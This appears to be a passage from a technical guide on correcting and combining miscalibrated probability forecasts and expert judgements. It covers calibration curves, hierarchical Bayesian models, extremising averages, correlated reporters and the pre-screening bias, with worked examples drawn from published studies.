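According to *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs*, this simpler version has improved the calibration of pooled geopolitical forecasts. It always leaves 50% unchanged, and the corrected probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 1. With any other intercept, the two don't add up to 1, which is an example of the problem with correcting numbers one at a time. In that case, the agent has to correct the probability of the claim and subtract the result from 1 to get the probability of the denial.

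### Fitting the curve

To fit the curve, the agent computes the probability of the actual record under each pair of slope and intercept. This probability, called the likelihood, is the product of c(p) for each true claim reported at p and 1 − c(p) for each false one. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (Guthrie and Franck, 2023) notes that this amounts to logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. No formula gives the best-fitting slope and intercept, so a computer has to search for them.

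The quiz reporter from the first section, who was right on 53% of the answers given at "50%" and 60% of those given at "90%", has a best-fitting slope of about 0.14, with a standard error of 0.12, and an intercept of 0.12. The 500 answers are enough to show that the slope is far below 1, but not that it is above zero. Fitting all the answers together also makes the correction at each level more precise. The 100 answers at "80%" alone estimate the accuracy at that level to within about 5 percentage points, while the fit estimates it to within 2.5, provided that the relationship is linear as assumed.

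A Bayesian agent multiplies the likelihood by a prior for the slope and intercept. Suppose its prior for the slope is a bell curve centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its prior for the intercept is weak. After the 500 answers, it estimates a slope of about 0.18 and reads "90%" as 62%. With only 50 answers and the same shares correct, it would estimate a slope of 0.44 and read "90%" as 69%. For a full answer, the agent averages the corrected probability over all the slopes and intercepts that remain plausible, as it averaged over two models above.

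The curve breaks down at reports of 0% and 100%, which have infinite log-odds. With any positive slope, c(1) = 1, so a single false claim reported at "100%" has a likelihood of zero under every such curve. A common fix is to replace 0 and 1 with 0.001 and 0.999 before fitting, but the result depends on the replacement values. With a slope of 0.5 and no intercept, "100%" becomes 97% if the agent replaces it with 99.9%, and 91% if it uses 99%. Such extreme values can also pull the whole fitted line towards them. An agent with enough reports of "100%" can instead treat them as a category with its own accuracy. That seems better for reporters like the economic forecasters in the first section, who were right only two-thirds of the time when they claimed to be certain.

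The agent may also want to check whether the reporter needs correcting. Guthrie and Franck compare a calibrated model, with slope 1 and intercept 0, with one that leaves both numbers free. If there are n forecasts and the two models start out equally likely, their approximation favours the free model only when its best-fitting curve gives the outcomes more than n times the probability that the calibrated model does.

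They tested this on win probabilities that the website FiveThirtyEight published for 868 ice hockey games. The calibrated model's posterior probability was 99%, although the best-fitting slope was 1.40, which suggests that the forecasts were too cautious. By their figures, the best-fitting curve made the outcomes only about eight times as probable as the calibrated model did, well short of the 868 times needed to favor the curve. For comparison, they generated random numbers over the same range as the forecasts, from 26% to 77%. The probability that these were calibrated was almost zero. Their best-fitting slope was 0.07, which moved them all to between 51% and 56%, near the 53% of games that home teams won.

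A verdict of "99% calibrated" is therefore weaker than it sounds. The requirement of n to 1 takes the place of a vague prior, under which large biases are about as plausible as small ones. An agent that expects small biases would be less reassured by the same games. In simulations with 30 to 5,000 forecasts, Guthrie and Franck detected miscalibration more reliably as the record grew. With few forecasts, however, forecasters who knew little and stayed close to 50% often appeared well calibrated. The method did about as well when they distorted the forecasts with a differently shaped curve, so assuming a straight line may be fairly safe for detecting miscalibration.

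### Correcting stated ranges

When a reporter gives a range instead of a probability, the agent has to correct its position and its width. Clemen and Lichtendahl do this with three bias parameters for an expert who states a median and the lower and upper limits of a 90% interval:

- β multiplies the stated median.
- α_L multiplies the distance from the median down to the lower limit.
- α_U multiplies the distance from the median up to the upper limit.

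A calibrated expert has a value of 1 for all three parameters. A value above 1 for either distance means the expert is overconfident on that side. The model spreads probability evenly between the corrected points and lets it decay gradually beyond the limits. The likelihood of each past outcome then depends on the parameters, so the agent can use the outcomes to update a vague prior for the parameters. The method assumes that each expert's parameters are constant and that past and future assessments are exchangeable, meaning their order makes no difference.

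Clemen and Lichtendahl applied the model to the space-debris expert from the first section, whose 90% intervals missed 18 of 26 outcomes. The posterior medians were 0.41 for β, 2.07 for α_L and 7.73 for α_U. So the expert's medians seemed about two and a half times too high, and the upper distances about one-eighth of the proper length.

They then corrected a 27th assessment, for the year after the study, in which the expert's lower limit, median and upper limit were 572, 712 and 865 objects. With the posterior medians alone, the corrected median is 0.41 × 712 = 292, the lower limit is 292 − 2.07 × 140 = 2, and the upper limit is 292 + 7.73 × 153 = 1,475. The full calculation, which averages over the uncertainty about all three parameters, gives a lower limit of 2, a median of 335 and an upper limit of 1,490. The expert's own limits were within about 150 objects of the median, but after correction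 the assessment provides little more than the number's order of magnitude.

There is very strong evidence for widening the expert's intervals but only weak evidence for moving the medians. The true number was below the stated median in 17 of the 26 years, compared with the 13 we would expect if the expert were calibrated. Multiplying every median by 0.7 would leave 13 outcomes below the median, and multiplying by 0.41 would leave 11, so the data hardly distinguish between these corrections. The posterior for β has two peaks because most years had either fairly few objects or several hundred.

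Hartley and French (2020), in *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement*, make the related criticism that three parameters are too many when the expert states only three numbers, so that the priors almost completely determine the result. Their own version leaves the median unchanged and corrects only the two distances, unless the expert states five numbers. The criticism is more persuasive about β, but it seems too strong as a general claim, because the 26 outcomes also provide information and clearly show that the intervals were too narrow.

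### A newcomer with no record

The first model treats each expert separately, so it can't correct one whose past assessments are unknown. In Clemen and Lichtendahl's second model, which is hierarchical, each expert's parameters are drawn from a population distribution that is itself uncertain. The agent starts with a prior for that distribution, updates it on the records of all seven experts in the debris study, and uses the result as its prior for the next expert.

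Judging from the seven records, a newcomer would probably be very overconfident. There is an 80% probability that their lower distances are too short and a 94% probability that their upper distances are. The medians are 1.83 for α_L, 5.07 for α_U and 0.79 for β. If the newcomer states 400, 450 and 500, the corrected numbers are 38, 417 and 1,202.

Most of this extra width comes from not knowing the newcomer, because the agent has to allow for an expert much worse or much better than the typical one. If it used only the three median values, it would get 264, 356 and 609, an interval less than a third as wide.

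The hierarchical model also changes the correction for experts who do have a record. For the expert above, the 27th assessment becomes 0, 374 and 1,418, which is close to the earlier result. But the parameters are more certain, because the other six experts' results help rule out some values. The probability that α_L is below 1.5 was 32% when the expert's own record was the only evidence, and it is almost zero in the hierarchical model.

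The same method works for reports like "90%". Suppose a population of reporters has slopes that average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and intercepts of zero. An agent should read a newcomer's "90%" as about 75%. If the newcomer's first few outcomes give an estimated slope of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.4, the agent should average that estimate with the population mean, weighting each by its precision. This gives a slope of 0.58 and a reading of 78%. If 16 times as many outcomes gave the same estimate, the standard error would be 0.1, the slope 0.82 and the reading 86%.

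This depends on the new expert belonging to the same population as the earlier ones. Seven experts from one study on space debris provide little evidence about an eighth, and even less about a cardiologist. Hartley and French group experts with similar judgements, so that an agent learns mainly from experts who resemble the one it is correcting.

### Bias that depends on the true value

A constant multiplier is too simple a correction for an expert who errs in different directions at different points on the scale. In *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models*, Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi (2020) found that fisheries experts tended to overestimate the status of depleted stocks and underestimate that of healthy ones. Stock status is the size of a fish population as a share of its size before fishing began.

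If an expert's estimates average 0.35 for stocks whose true status is 0.2 and 0.65 for stocks whose true status is 0.8, multiplying all the estimates by the same number can't correct both errors. Perälä and colleagues let the bias be any smooth function of the true value. Their prior for this function is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which nearby points tend to have similar heights. Stocks with known status provide information about the curve's height at some points, and the model estimates the rest, with more uncertainty where there are fewer of these stocks. A separate parameter measures how far to trust the expert's statements of uncertainty.

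This curve gives the expected report for each true value, the reverse of a calibration curve, so the agent needs Bayes' rule to infer the true value from a new report. Reading the curve backwards, and turning 0.35 into 0.2, could be a serious mistake. An expert with weak evidence may sensibly keep all estimates close to the average stock. Such an expert will overestimate depleted stocks and underestimate healthy ones, even if the stocks estimated at 0.35 do average 0.35. The full model can handle this because it also estimates how widely the reports scatter and weights each possible true value by its prior probability.

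The case study used six experts and 20 stocks. The researchers predicted each stock from all six experts' combined reports, after fitting the model to the other 19 stocks. On average, the best version gave the true value a probability density only 1.18 times as high as a uniform guess did. Its 90% intervals contained the true value for 80% of the stocks, while individual experts' own 90% intervals did so for 35% to 100%.

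Perälä and colleagues attribute the small average gain to complete failures on one or two stocks, since most of the predictions were quite informative. For one stock, a single very bad assessment ruined the predictions of two versions of the model. The hierarchical versions, in which experts with similar backgrounds share part of their bias, were more robust to such outliers. Perälä and colleagues conclude that every version improved on the uncorrected experts, but in their results two versions did worse than the best single expert. A flexible curve fitted to 20 cases can evidently do harm, so an agent should test it on cases left out of the fit before relying on it.

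### How much data a correction needs

Clemen and Lichtendahl present their example as a reply to the objection that correcting an expert takes a great deal of data. The reply works for extreme overconfidence, which 26 outcomes are enough to reveal, but milder biases take more outcomes to measure. If a reporter uses "50%", "60%", "70%", "80%" and "90%" equally often and the true slope is 0.5, an agent needs about 130 outcomes to reduce the slope's standard error to 0.25. An estimate of 0.5 would then be two standard errors below 1. About 50 outcomes are enough if the agent can safely assume that the intercept is zero.

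In *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019), confidence that the corrected forecasts beat the originals grows with the square root of the size of the record, so doubling that confidence takes four times as many outcomes. Guthrie and Franck (2024) report in *BRcal* that their calibration test behaves sensibly with as few as 30 forecasts. But with so few, it will often fail to detect a bias that matters.

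A good fit to past reports can also be misleading. *Probability aggregation in time-series*, which models how experts' beliefs change over time, describes a correction from that 2014 paper that was well calibrated on the data used to fit it but overconfident on new data.

Collecting outcomes is often the hardest part. Perälä and colleagues give plant surveys as an easy case, because someone can measure a few plots exactly and compare the measurements with an expert's visual estimates. For rare events such as reactor failures, there may never be a useful record of those events, in which case the agent has to rely on a record from other questions.

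### Whether the record still applies

Budescu and Johnson's reanalysis of two basketball experiments shows that applying a correction learned in one setting to another can be risky. In the first experiment, 45 people took three shots from each of 12 places on the court and stated their confidence before each shot. At the same stated confidence, each extra foot of distance lowered the odds of scoring by about 8%. An agent who learned a calibration curve from close shots would therefore trust the same people too much when they shot from farther away.

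The second experiment had 42 participants and seven distances. Once Budescu and Johnson controlled for distance and for differences between people, stated confidence no longer detectably predicted whether a shot went in. It had seemed informative in the pooled data largely because people were less confident further from the basket. An agent who knew the player's distance from the basket would have learned little or nothing from the report.

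In the first experiment, a person one standard deviation above average had about 1.6 times the average person's odds of scoring at the same confidence and distance, though this may reflect basketball skill as much as how people use confidence numbers. Letting the slope vary from person to person did not improve the fit. If that held more widely, an agent could share one slope among many reporters and use each person's record mainly to estimate an intercept, but one basketball experiment is too little evidence to assume it does.

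An agent can handle different subjects by adding another level to the hierarchy. The reporter in the previous section who was more accurate about medicine than about law would have a curve for each subject, both drawn from that person's distribution of curves. A new subject would start from this distribution, and its correction would become more specific as outcomes arrived. Perälä and colleagues suggest something similar for fish stocks that differ in kind, but add that if the kinds are different enough, a record from one provides no information about another.

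The reporter may also change. *Bias, Information, Noise*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, analyses four-year forecasting tournaments in which training and teamwork both affected accuracy, so a curve from before a training course may not apply afterwards. Reporters who see their own mistakes may start to correct themselves. If someone who used to say "90%" has learned to say "75%", an agent that still halves the log-odds will turn this into 63%, correcting the same bias twice.

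Exchangeability can fail even within a single set of assessments. In the debris data, the true number was below the expert's median in nine of the first 17 years and in eight of the last nine. This could be chance, especially since the split between early and late years was chosen after looking at the data. But if the medians did become too high in later years, a constant β would correct the 27th year's median too little.

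A simple way to allow for drift is to give each outcome 2% less weight than the one after it. The weights add up to at most 50, so the agent never becomes more certain than 50 outcomes would justify. Suppose a reporter's "90%" claims were true 60% of the time in the first 100 cases, and have been true 80% of the time in the 20 since a training course. Weighting all 120 outcomes equally gives an estimate of 63%, and discounting the older ones gives 67%. Faster discounting would bring the estimate closer to 80%, but would also make it more sensitive to chance. An agent that knows the date of the course can do better by fitting a separate curve to the later reports, with the earlier curve as its prior.

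## Combining several miscalibrated reporters

Averaging several people's reports can give the wrong answer even when every reporter is perfectly calibrated. Suppose two people each start at 50%, examine some evidence, and report 70%. The average is 70%, but the right answer depends on how much their evidence overlaps. Each person's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given whether the claim is true, an agent who hears both reports should multiply the ratios, which gives odds of 5.4 to 1, or 84%. If both people looked at the same evidence, the second report adds nothing, and the agent should stay at 70%. If half of the log-odds behind each report come from a source they both read, the agent should count that half only once and end at 78%.

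As with a single reporter, the answer also depends on where the reporters started. If they share a prior and have independent evidence, then

posterior odds = prior odds × (first reported odds ÷ prior odds) × (second reported odds ÷ prior odds)

Two reports of 70% together warrant 93% confidence if the shared prior was 30%, but only 38% if it was 90%, because each person must have found evidence against the claim to go from 90% to 70%.

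Averaging can make calibrated reports underconfident. Suppose half of all claims are true, and each of two people says either 70% or 30% and is calibrated. Their average is 70% only when both say 70%, and 84% of those claims are true. The average can be underconfident even if each person is overconfident. If they say 80% when they should say 70%, two agreeing reports average 80%, which is still below 84%. In the earlier five-report example, people said 90% and were right 70% of the time. Their average of 90% is too high when two people agree (84% is warranted) and too low when three do (93% is warranted).

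For a calibrated reporter, the variance of the stated probabilities equals their covariance with the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 or 0. Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who learns the first of two coin tosses and gives the probability that both are heads. The forecaster says 0% or 50%, and the variance and the covariance are both 0.0625. When several calibrated reporters are averaged, the result has their average covariance with the outcomes but less than their average variance, because their differences partly cancel. So when the average rises by one point, the share of true claims tends to rise by more than one point. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) shows that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always suboptimal, and that no set of information could have produced it.

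### What a weighted average assumes

A weighted average can still be the right answer for an agent with certain beliefs about the reporters. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, consider an agent who can't specify all the likelihoods and states only the average report it expects from each person. The agent wants a formula for its posterior that is coherent whatever the rest of its beliefs about the reports may be. As Valsecchi (2008) explains in *Learning from Experts*, only a linear formula meets this condition. For one reporter, it can be written as

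posterior = p + λ × (q − m)

where p is the agent's prior, q is the report, m is the average report the agent expects, and λ is a weight. Each further reporter adds another term. If m equals p, the formula is a weighted average of the prior and the report, known as a linear pool.

The formula has to be linear because a prior must equal the average of the posteriors the agent expects. The average of a linear formula depends only on the mean report, while the average of a nonlinear one also depends on how spread out the reports are, which this agent hasn't specified.

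The term m allows for some miscalibration. Suppose the agent starts at 30% and uses a weight of 0.5. If it expects a doctor's reports to average 30%, a report of "90%" moves it to 60%. If it knows that the doctor tends to give high numbers and so expects an average of 60%, the same report moves it only to 45%.

Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, works out the likelihoods that a linear pool implies. In the first case above, the doctor must be 3.5 times as likely to say "90%" if the claim is true as if it is false. Romeijn also connects the weight to a reporter's tendency to favour true claims over false ones. Someone who votes for 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones scores 0.4 on this tendency. If an agent who starts at even odds treats a vote in favour as a report of 100% and gives it a weight of 0.4, the agent's new probability is 70%, the correct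 posterior.

Genest and Schervish also derive a product formula, for an agent who considers the reporters independent given that the claim is true, and also given that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of report 1 × likelihood ratio of report 2 × …

Each reporter's likelihood ratio can come from that reporter's own record, so miscalibration causes no special difficulty here. The independence assumption is more difficult, and *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* calls it a common simplification.

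A linear pool with nonnegative weights can't reach the 84% of the opening example, since a weighted average never exceeds its largest input. Reaching it would require a weight of 0.86 on each report and −0.72 on the agent's own prior. Romeijn recounts that Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera found that an agent's weight on its own opinion must be zero or negative if the reporters started from the agent's prior and then gathered more evidence. The negative weight compensates for the prior being part of every report. But the same weights would give a probability of 136% if both reporters said "100%", so they work only if reporters avoid extreme probabilities.

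Romeijn describes a 2020 argument by Baccelli and Stewart that linear pooling is inconsistent with deferring to experts and that, under some further assumptions, geometric pooling is the only coherent method. For a yes-or-no claim, geometric pooling combines log-odds instead of probabilities. Romeijn answers that one could reject assumptions such as a common prior as too strict. An agent with miscalibrated reporters has no reason to defer to them, so the argument doesn't settle which pooling method it should use. The stronger reason to avoid linear pooling is that it can't add up separate evidence.

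### Whether to correct or average first

An agent with a record of outcomes could correct each report before averaging, or average first and correct the result. Turner and colleagues (2014) compared these options in a study that Han and Budescu (2022) review in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*. The data came from a website where 1,401 volunteers gave probabilities for world events, such as a Greek default. Turner and colleagues used 176 yes-or-no questions about whether something would happen by a certain date.

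Every method used the linear-in-log-odds curve from the previous section. The hierarchical versions gave each person a separate curve, and the others used one curve for everybody. Turner and colleagues fitted each method to 90% of the questions and tested it on the remaining 10%, repeating this until they had used every question for testing.

| Method | Brier score | Improvement on simple average |
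|---|---|---|
| Average probabilities, then correct | 0.120 | 21.9% |
| Correct, then average probabilities | 0.123 | 19.7% |
| Correct, then average log-odds | 0.112 | 26.7% |
| Individual curves, then average probabilities | 0.141 | 8% |
| Individual curves, then average log-odds | 0.110 | 28.2% |

Averaging on the log-odds scale worked best. One reason is that an average of corrected probabilities generally needs correcting again. On the log-odds scale, if the same linear correction applies to every reporter, averaging the corrected reports gives the same result as correcting their average.

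Fitting a separate curve for each participant added little. The best hierarchical method had the lowest average score, but its simpler counterpart beat it on 131 of the 176 questions, so the hierarchical method's advantage came from a small number of questions. Some participants had answered only one question, which gives an agent almost no information about their personal curve. The improvements are also uncertain. For the method that averages probabilities and then corrects them, the 95% interval runs from 8.8% to 35.4%.

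The fitted curve may not suit other questions. The best method with a shared curve had a slope of 1.16 and an intercept that roughly halved the odds, so an average of "70%" became 57% and "20%" became 9%. Most of the events did not happen, so the intercept reflects a low base rate and would make probabilities too low on questions where "yes" and "no" are equally common.

### Extremising the average

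Extremising means pushing an average away from 50%. The usual formula is Karmarkar's equation from the previous section, with an exponent greater than 1.

In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) say they first tried this on a forecasting tournament and were surprised that it helped. They offer two explanations.

The first is the lopsided error near the ends of the scale, described in the first section. Suppose the best available probability is 90%, and three people's log-odds are 2 too low, correct and 2 too high. They report 55%, 90% and 98.5%, which average 81%. Random error has pulled the mean towards 50%, but the median is still 90%.

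The other explanation also applies to the median. People who know they are missing information should moderate their forecasts, and this can make them well calibrated. But different people are missing different information, so the group knows more than any member. If each person multiplies their log-odds by c to allow for what they don't know, raising the odds to the power 1/c reverses this. Baron and colleagues stress that the moderation isn't a bias, because nobody asked the forecasters how confident the group should be.

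If both explanations are right, the mean should need more extremising than the median, and forecasts from people who know less should need more than those from experts. Baron and colleagues tested this on 80 binary questions from the tournament's first year, when 1,973 people took part. For each question, they split the forecasters by self-rated expertise and found the exponent that gave the best overall Brier score.

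| Group and method | Best exponent | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits both explanations. The corrections are large, with an exponent of 3.08 turning an average of 70% into 93%. After extremising, the less expert group scored better than the more expert group, although its raw averages were worse. The scores come from the same questions used to choose the exponents, so they probably overstate the gain somewhat. The method also assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction, which Baron and colleagues call plausible but do not test.

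Extremising a group's average is compatible with pulling an overconfident person's reports towards 50%, the usual correction in the previous section, because the group's exponent also depends on its size. If the reporters have independent evidence and the prior is 50%, the right exponent for their average log-odds is the number of reporters multiplied by their individual slope. Two calibrated people have an exponent of 2, which turns 70% into 84%. The people in the five-report example have individual slopes of 0.39, so their group exponent is 1.93, which turns 90% into 98.6%. An agent should therefore not apply an exponent learned from a crowd to a single person or to a crowd of a different size.

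The formula can also move the average in the wrong direction when the prior is far from 50%. Suppose an event happens in 10% of similar cases, and two people with independent evidence each raise their probability to 30%. Combining their evidence gives 62%, but extremising with an exponent of 2 would lower the average from 30% to 16%. Satopää and Ungar instead move forecasts away from their long-run mean, which handles such cases better.

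Not every set of forecasts needs extremising. Baron and colleagues later found cases where the best exponent was below 1, presumably because the original judgements were much too extreme. Han and Budescu examined economists' forecasts of European inflation, growth and unemployment, about 10,000 of each. Each forecast spread probability over a range of values, and they calculated the exponent that would have worked best given the outcome. The median was 0.91 for inflation, 1.05 for growth and 0.73 for unemployment, so many of the individual forecasts were too extreme, though their average might still have been too cautious.

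### Separating bias, information and noise

How much a group can improve on its members depends on why the members are wrong. The model of Satopää and colleagues separates errors caused by bias, lack of information, and noise. In their example, a forecaster predicts whether two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads. With no information about the tosses, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, which is bias. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss says 50% if it was heads and 0% if it was tails, and this variation reflects information. A forecaster who is given the result of an unrelated toss, without knowing that it is unrelated, also says 50% or 0%, but this variation is noise.

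In the full model, an event happens if a hidden quantity Z is above zero. Z follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The forecaster's impression of Z, called X, also follows a bell curve.

- Bias is the mean of X minus the mean of Z.
- Information is the covariance of X and Z, which ranges from 0 to 1.
- Noise is the variance of X minus that covariance.

The forecaster reports the probability Φ(X/√(1 − information)), where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve is below x. This assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. If they were aware, they would correct for both, and their reports would be indistinguishable from those of an unbiased, noise-free forecaster with less information.

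Noise alone can produce severe overconfidence in this model. Suppose events happen half the time, and an unbiased forecaster has information and noise of 0.5 each. Events that this forecaster puts at 90% happen only 70% of the time. If ten such forecasters have the same information but independent noise, and all say "90%", the right probability is 87%. Most of the overconfidence disappears, even though the group has no more information than one member. If they had different information, the right probability would be higher.

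Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the four-year tournaments from the previous section, which the US intelligence community sponsored. They studied three ways of improving forecasts: training people in probabilistic reasoning, putting them in teams, and identifying the most talented. Each worked mainly by reducing noise, including the training, which was meant to reduce bias. According to the summary in Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, training reduced noise a little, while teamwork reduced it a lot, improved information in the short term, and reduced bias in the long term.

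"Noise" here means any variation unrelated to the outcome. The main version of the model gives each group a single bias, so if one member always forecasts too high and another too low, their difference counts as noise. An agent with separate records for each member could correct them individually, so it may be able to remove some of this noise without averaging.

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) used the same approach to compare ways of combining forecasts. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and Bayesian methods also reduced bias and extracted more information. This fits the opening example, where averaging could not add up two people's separate evidence.

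### Errors that reporters share

Averaging does not reduce a bias that everyone shares. Suppose each person's estimates are 10 percentage points too high on average and also have independent noise with a standard deviation of 15 points. The root-mean-square error is 18 points for one person, 11 for the average of ten people and 10.1 for the average of a hundred. Adding more people after that barely reduces the error. If the bias is the same on every question, an agent can measure it on past questions and subtract it, as the intercept in Turner and colleagues' curve did.

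People can also share an error on one question only, for example because they all read the same misleading article. The agent can't subtract such an error, since its direction varies from question to question, but it can allow for the resulting correlation. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) supposes that each reporter receives a numerical signal, and that the signals follow bell curves with opposite means for true and false claims but the same correlations. The correct combination is then a weighted sum of the reporters' log-odds. If n reporters are equally good and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the agent should add up their log-odds and divide the total by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. They are then worth as much as

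n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reporters. The table shows the right probability when the agent starts at even odds and every reporter is calibrated and says "70%".

| Reporters | No correlation | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 80% | 76% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 89% | 80% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 95% | 83% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 97% | 84% |

With a correlation of 0.5, an unlimited crowd is worth only two independent people. More generally, Jacobs shows in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* that a group of dependent experts is worth an equal or smaller number of independent ones, though in some cases the analysis gives only upper and lower limits for that number. Jacobs considers the high correlation between experts' opinions the main difficulty in combining them, and recommends either modelling it or training experts to form more independent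 opinions.

When reporters are not equally good, correlation can have stranger effects. Suppose reporter A's signals average 1 for true claims and −1 for false ones, while B's average only 0.5 and −0.5. All have a standard deviation of 1, and the two reporters' errors have a correlation of 0.8. If both are calibrated and both say "70%", the correct probability is 50%. B's signals are usually weak, so B says "70%" only when its signal is unusually high, and such a signal probably contains an upward error that A shares. Once the agent allows for this, A's signal is as strong evidence against the claim as B's is for it.

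An agent can estimate these correlations from a record of outcomes. From each reporter's stated log-odds on a true claim, it subtracts that reporter's average for true claims. It does the same for false claims, then measures how the remainders correlate between reporters. But ten reporters have 45 pairs, and most records are too short to estimate so many correlations well. The agent can instead assume one correlation for all pairs, or group similar reporters, as Hartley and French do. They note that early Bayesian models treated experts as interchangeable and ignored their calibration, which often made the combined answer far too certain.

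Many practical studies weight the experts instead of modelling them. In Cooke's Classical model, the most widely used version of the linear pool, experts first answer questions whose answers the analyst knows. An expert's weight depends on how well their stated ranges match those answers and on how narrow the ranges are. Hartley and French acknowledge that the method is transparent and has performed well in more than 80 studies. But it often gives most experts a weight of zero. It also doesn't correct experts' biases, so an expert who is always wrong in the same way has little influence, even though an agent who corrected the bias could learn a lot from them. Nor does the method account for correlations between experts.

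Without outcomes, an agent can't easily tell a shared bias from the truth. *Probability aggregation in time-series* groups forecasters by self-rated expertise and assumes that each group multiplies the correct log-odds by its own constant, apart from noise. If every group's constant were twice as large and the correct log-odds were half as large, the reports would be the same. An agent can therefore use reports alone to estimate whether one group exaggerates more than another, but it needs outcomes to determine whether either group is overconfident.

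## Separating bias from belief when outcomes are unknown

An agent often has to use reports on questions whose answers it won't learn in time, if ever, such as whether a waste store will leak within a century or what started an old fire. The agent may learn nothing about whether the reporter is overconfident, even from a thousand such reports.

Suppose a reporter answers yes-or-no questions and says "90%" every time. As in the section on records of outcomes, the agent gives a probability of 0.8 to a model in which the reporter is calibrated, and 0.2 to a model in which only 60% of the answers are right. In that section, ten outcomes changed these probabilities a great deal. Here the agent sees no outcomes and has no opinion about any of the questions, so the probability that the next answer is right is

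0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84

The agent also gives the thousandth answer a probability of 0.84. Under both models, the reporter is certain to say "90%", and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to an agent with no opinion about the question. No report favours either model, so the agent's probabilities for the models stay at 0.8 and 0.2.

The agent is certain that either about 900 or about 600 of the thousand answers are right. The 0.84 is the average of those two accuracies, weighted by their probabilities, and not the reporter's real accuracy. The distinction doesn't affect a bet on one answer, but it matters for a plan that needs ten answers to all be right. The chance of that is 28%, almost all of it from the calibrated model. An agent that treated the answers as independent, each with a 0.84 probability of being right, would calculate 17%.

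The reports would help the agent tell the two models apart if the models predicted different numbers, as they did for the informative and alarmist doctors in an earlier section. But the agent would then need to know how often each kind of doctor says "90%", which it can't learn from one doctor's reports.

### When the agent has an opinion about the claim

The agent can learn something about the reporter if it already has an opinion about the claim. Suppose it gives a claim a probability of 0.2, and the reporter says that the claim is true. Assume that under each model the reporter is equally accurate on true and false claims. The joint probability of each combination and the report is then:

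| Reporter model | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.144 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.064 |
| Right 60% of the time | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.024 | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.064 |

The four numbers add up to 0.296. Cases where the claim is true account for 0.168 of this, so the claim's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.57. The "60%" model accounts for 0.088, so its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.30.

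The agent trusts the reporter less after this report because the agent thought the claim was probably false, and a less accurate reporter is more likely to endorse a false claim. The report had a probability of 0.26 under the calibrated model and 0.44 under the "60%" model. If the reporter had called the claim false, the probability of the "60%" model would have fallen to 0.16 and the probability of the claim to 0.045.

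### Using the same report twice

The correct calculation lowers the agent's trust in the reporter and raises the probability of the claim in a single update. If the agent instead adjusts its trust first and then uses the adjusted trust to interpret the report, it counts the same report twice. In the example above, the agent would first raise the probability of the "60%" model to 0.30. It would then return to its prior of 0.2 for the claim and update on the report with the new weights, under which the reporter is right 81% of the time. This gives the claim a probability of 0.52 instead of the correct 0.57.

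Hsiaw and Cheng (2016), in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, call this mistake pre-screening. They argue that it explains why people who disagree about economics, climate change or medicine often also disagree about which experts are credible. When the reporter agrees with the agent that the claim is false, a pre-screening agent lowers its probability for the claim slightly too far, to 0.042 instead of the correct 0.045. The agent therefore gives too little weight to reports that contradict its belief and too much to reports that agree with it, which looks like confirmation bias.

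The order in which the agent hears the reports also matters. Suppose an agent at even odds hears one reporter call a claim true and another call it false. It considers the reporters independent and applies the same two models to each. The reports should cancel and leave the agent at 50%. A pre-screening agent moves to 84% after the first report, becomes suspicious of the second reporter for contradicting its new belief, and ends at 56%. If it hears the reports in the opposite order, it ends at 44%. Hsiaw and Cheng find that such differences arise even among people who share the same priors and information and make the same mistake, and that different first impressions of an expert can cause lasting disagreement about the facts.

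### Whether to judge a source by what it says

Some people object to the correct calculation too, because it still makes trust depend on whether the reporter agrees with the agent. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann use a simple model in which a witness is either fully reliable or says "yes" with a fixed probability regardless of the truth. After a "yes", trust in the witness rises only if the claim's prior probability was higher than the probability that an unreliable witness would say "yes".

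Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 0.2, the witness has a 0.8 probability of being reliable, and an unreliable witness says "yes" half the time. A "yes" raises the claim's probability to 0.69 and lowers trust in the witness to 0.62. If a second, independent witness of the same kind also says "yes", the claim's probability rises to 0.95 and trust in the first witness rises to 0.85, above the initial 0.8. This happens because independent people are unlikely to make the same improbable claim unless it is true. An agent that refused to judge witnesses by what they say could not infer from their agreement that either is more likely to be reliable.

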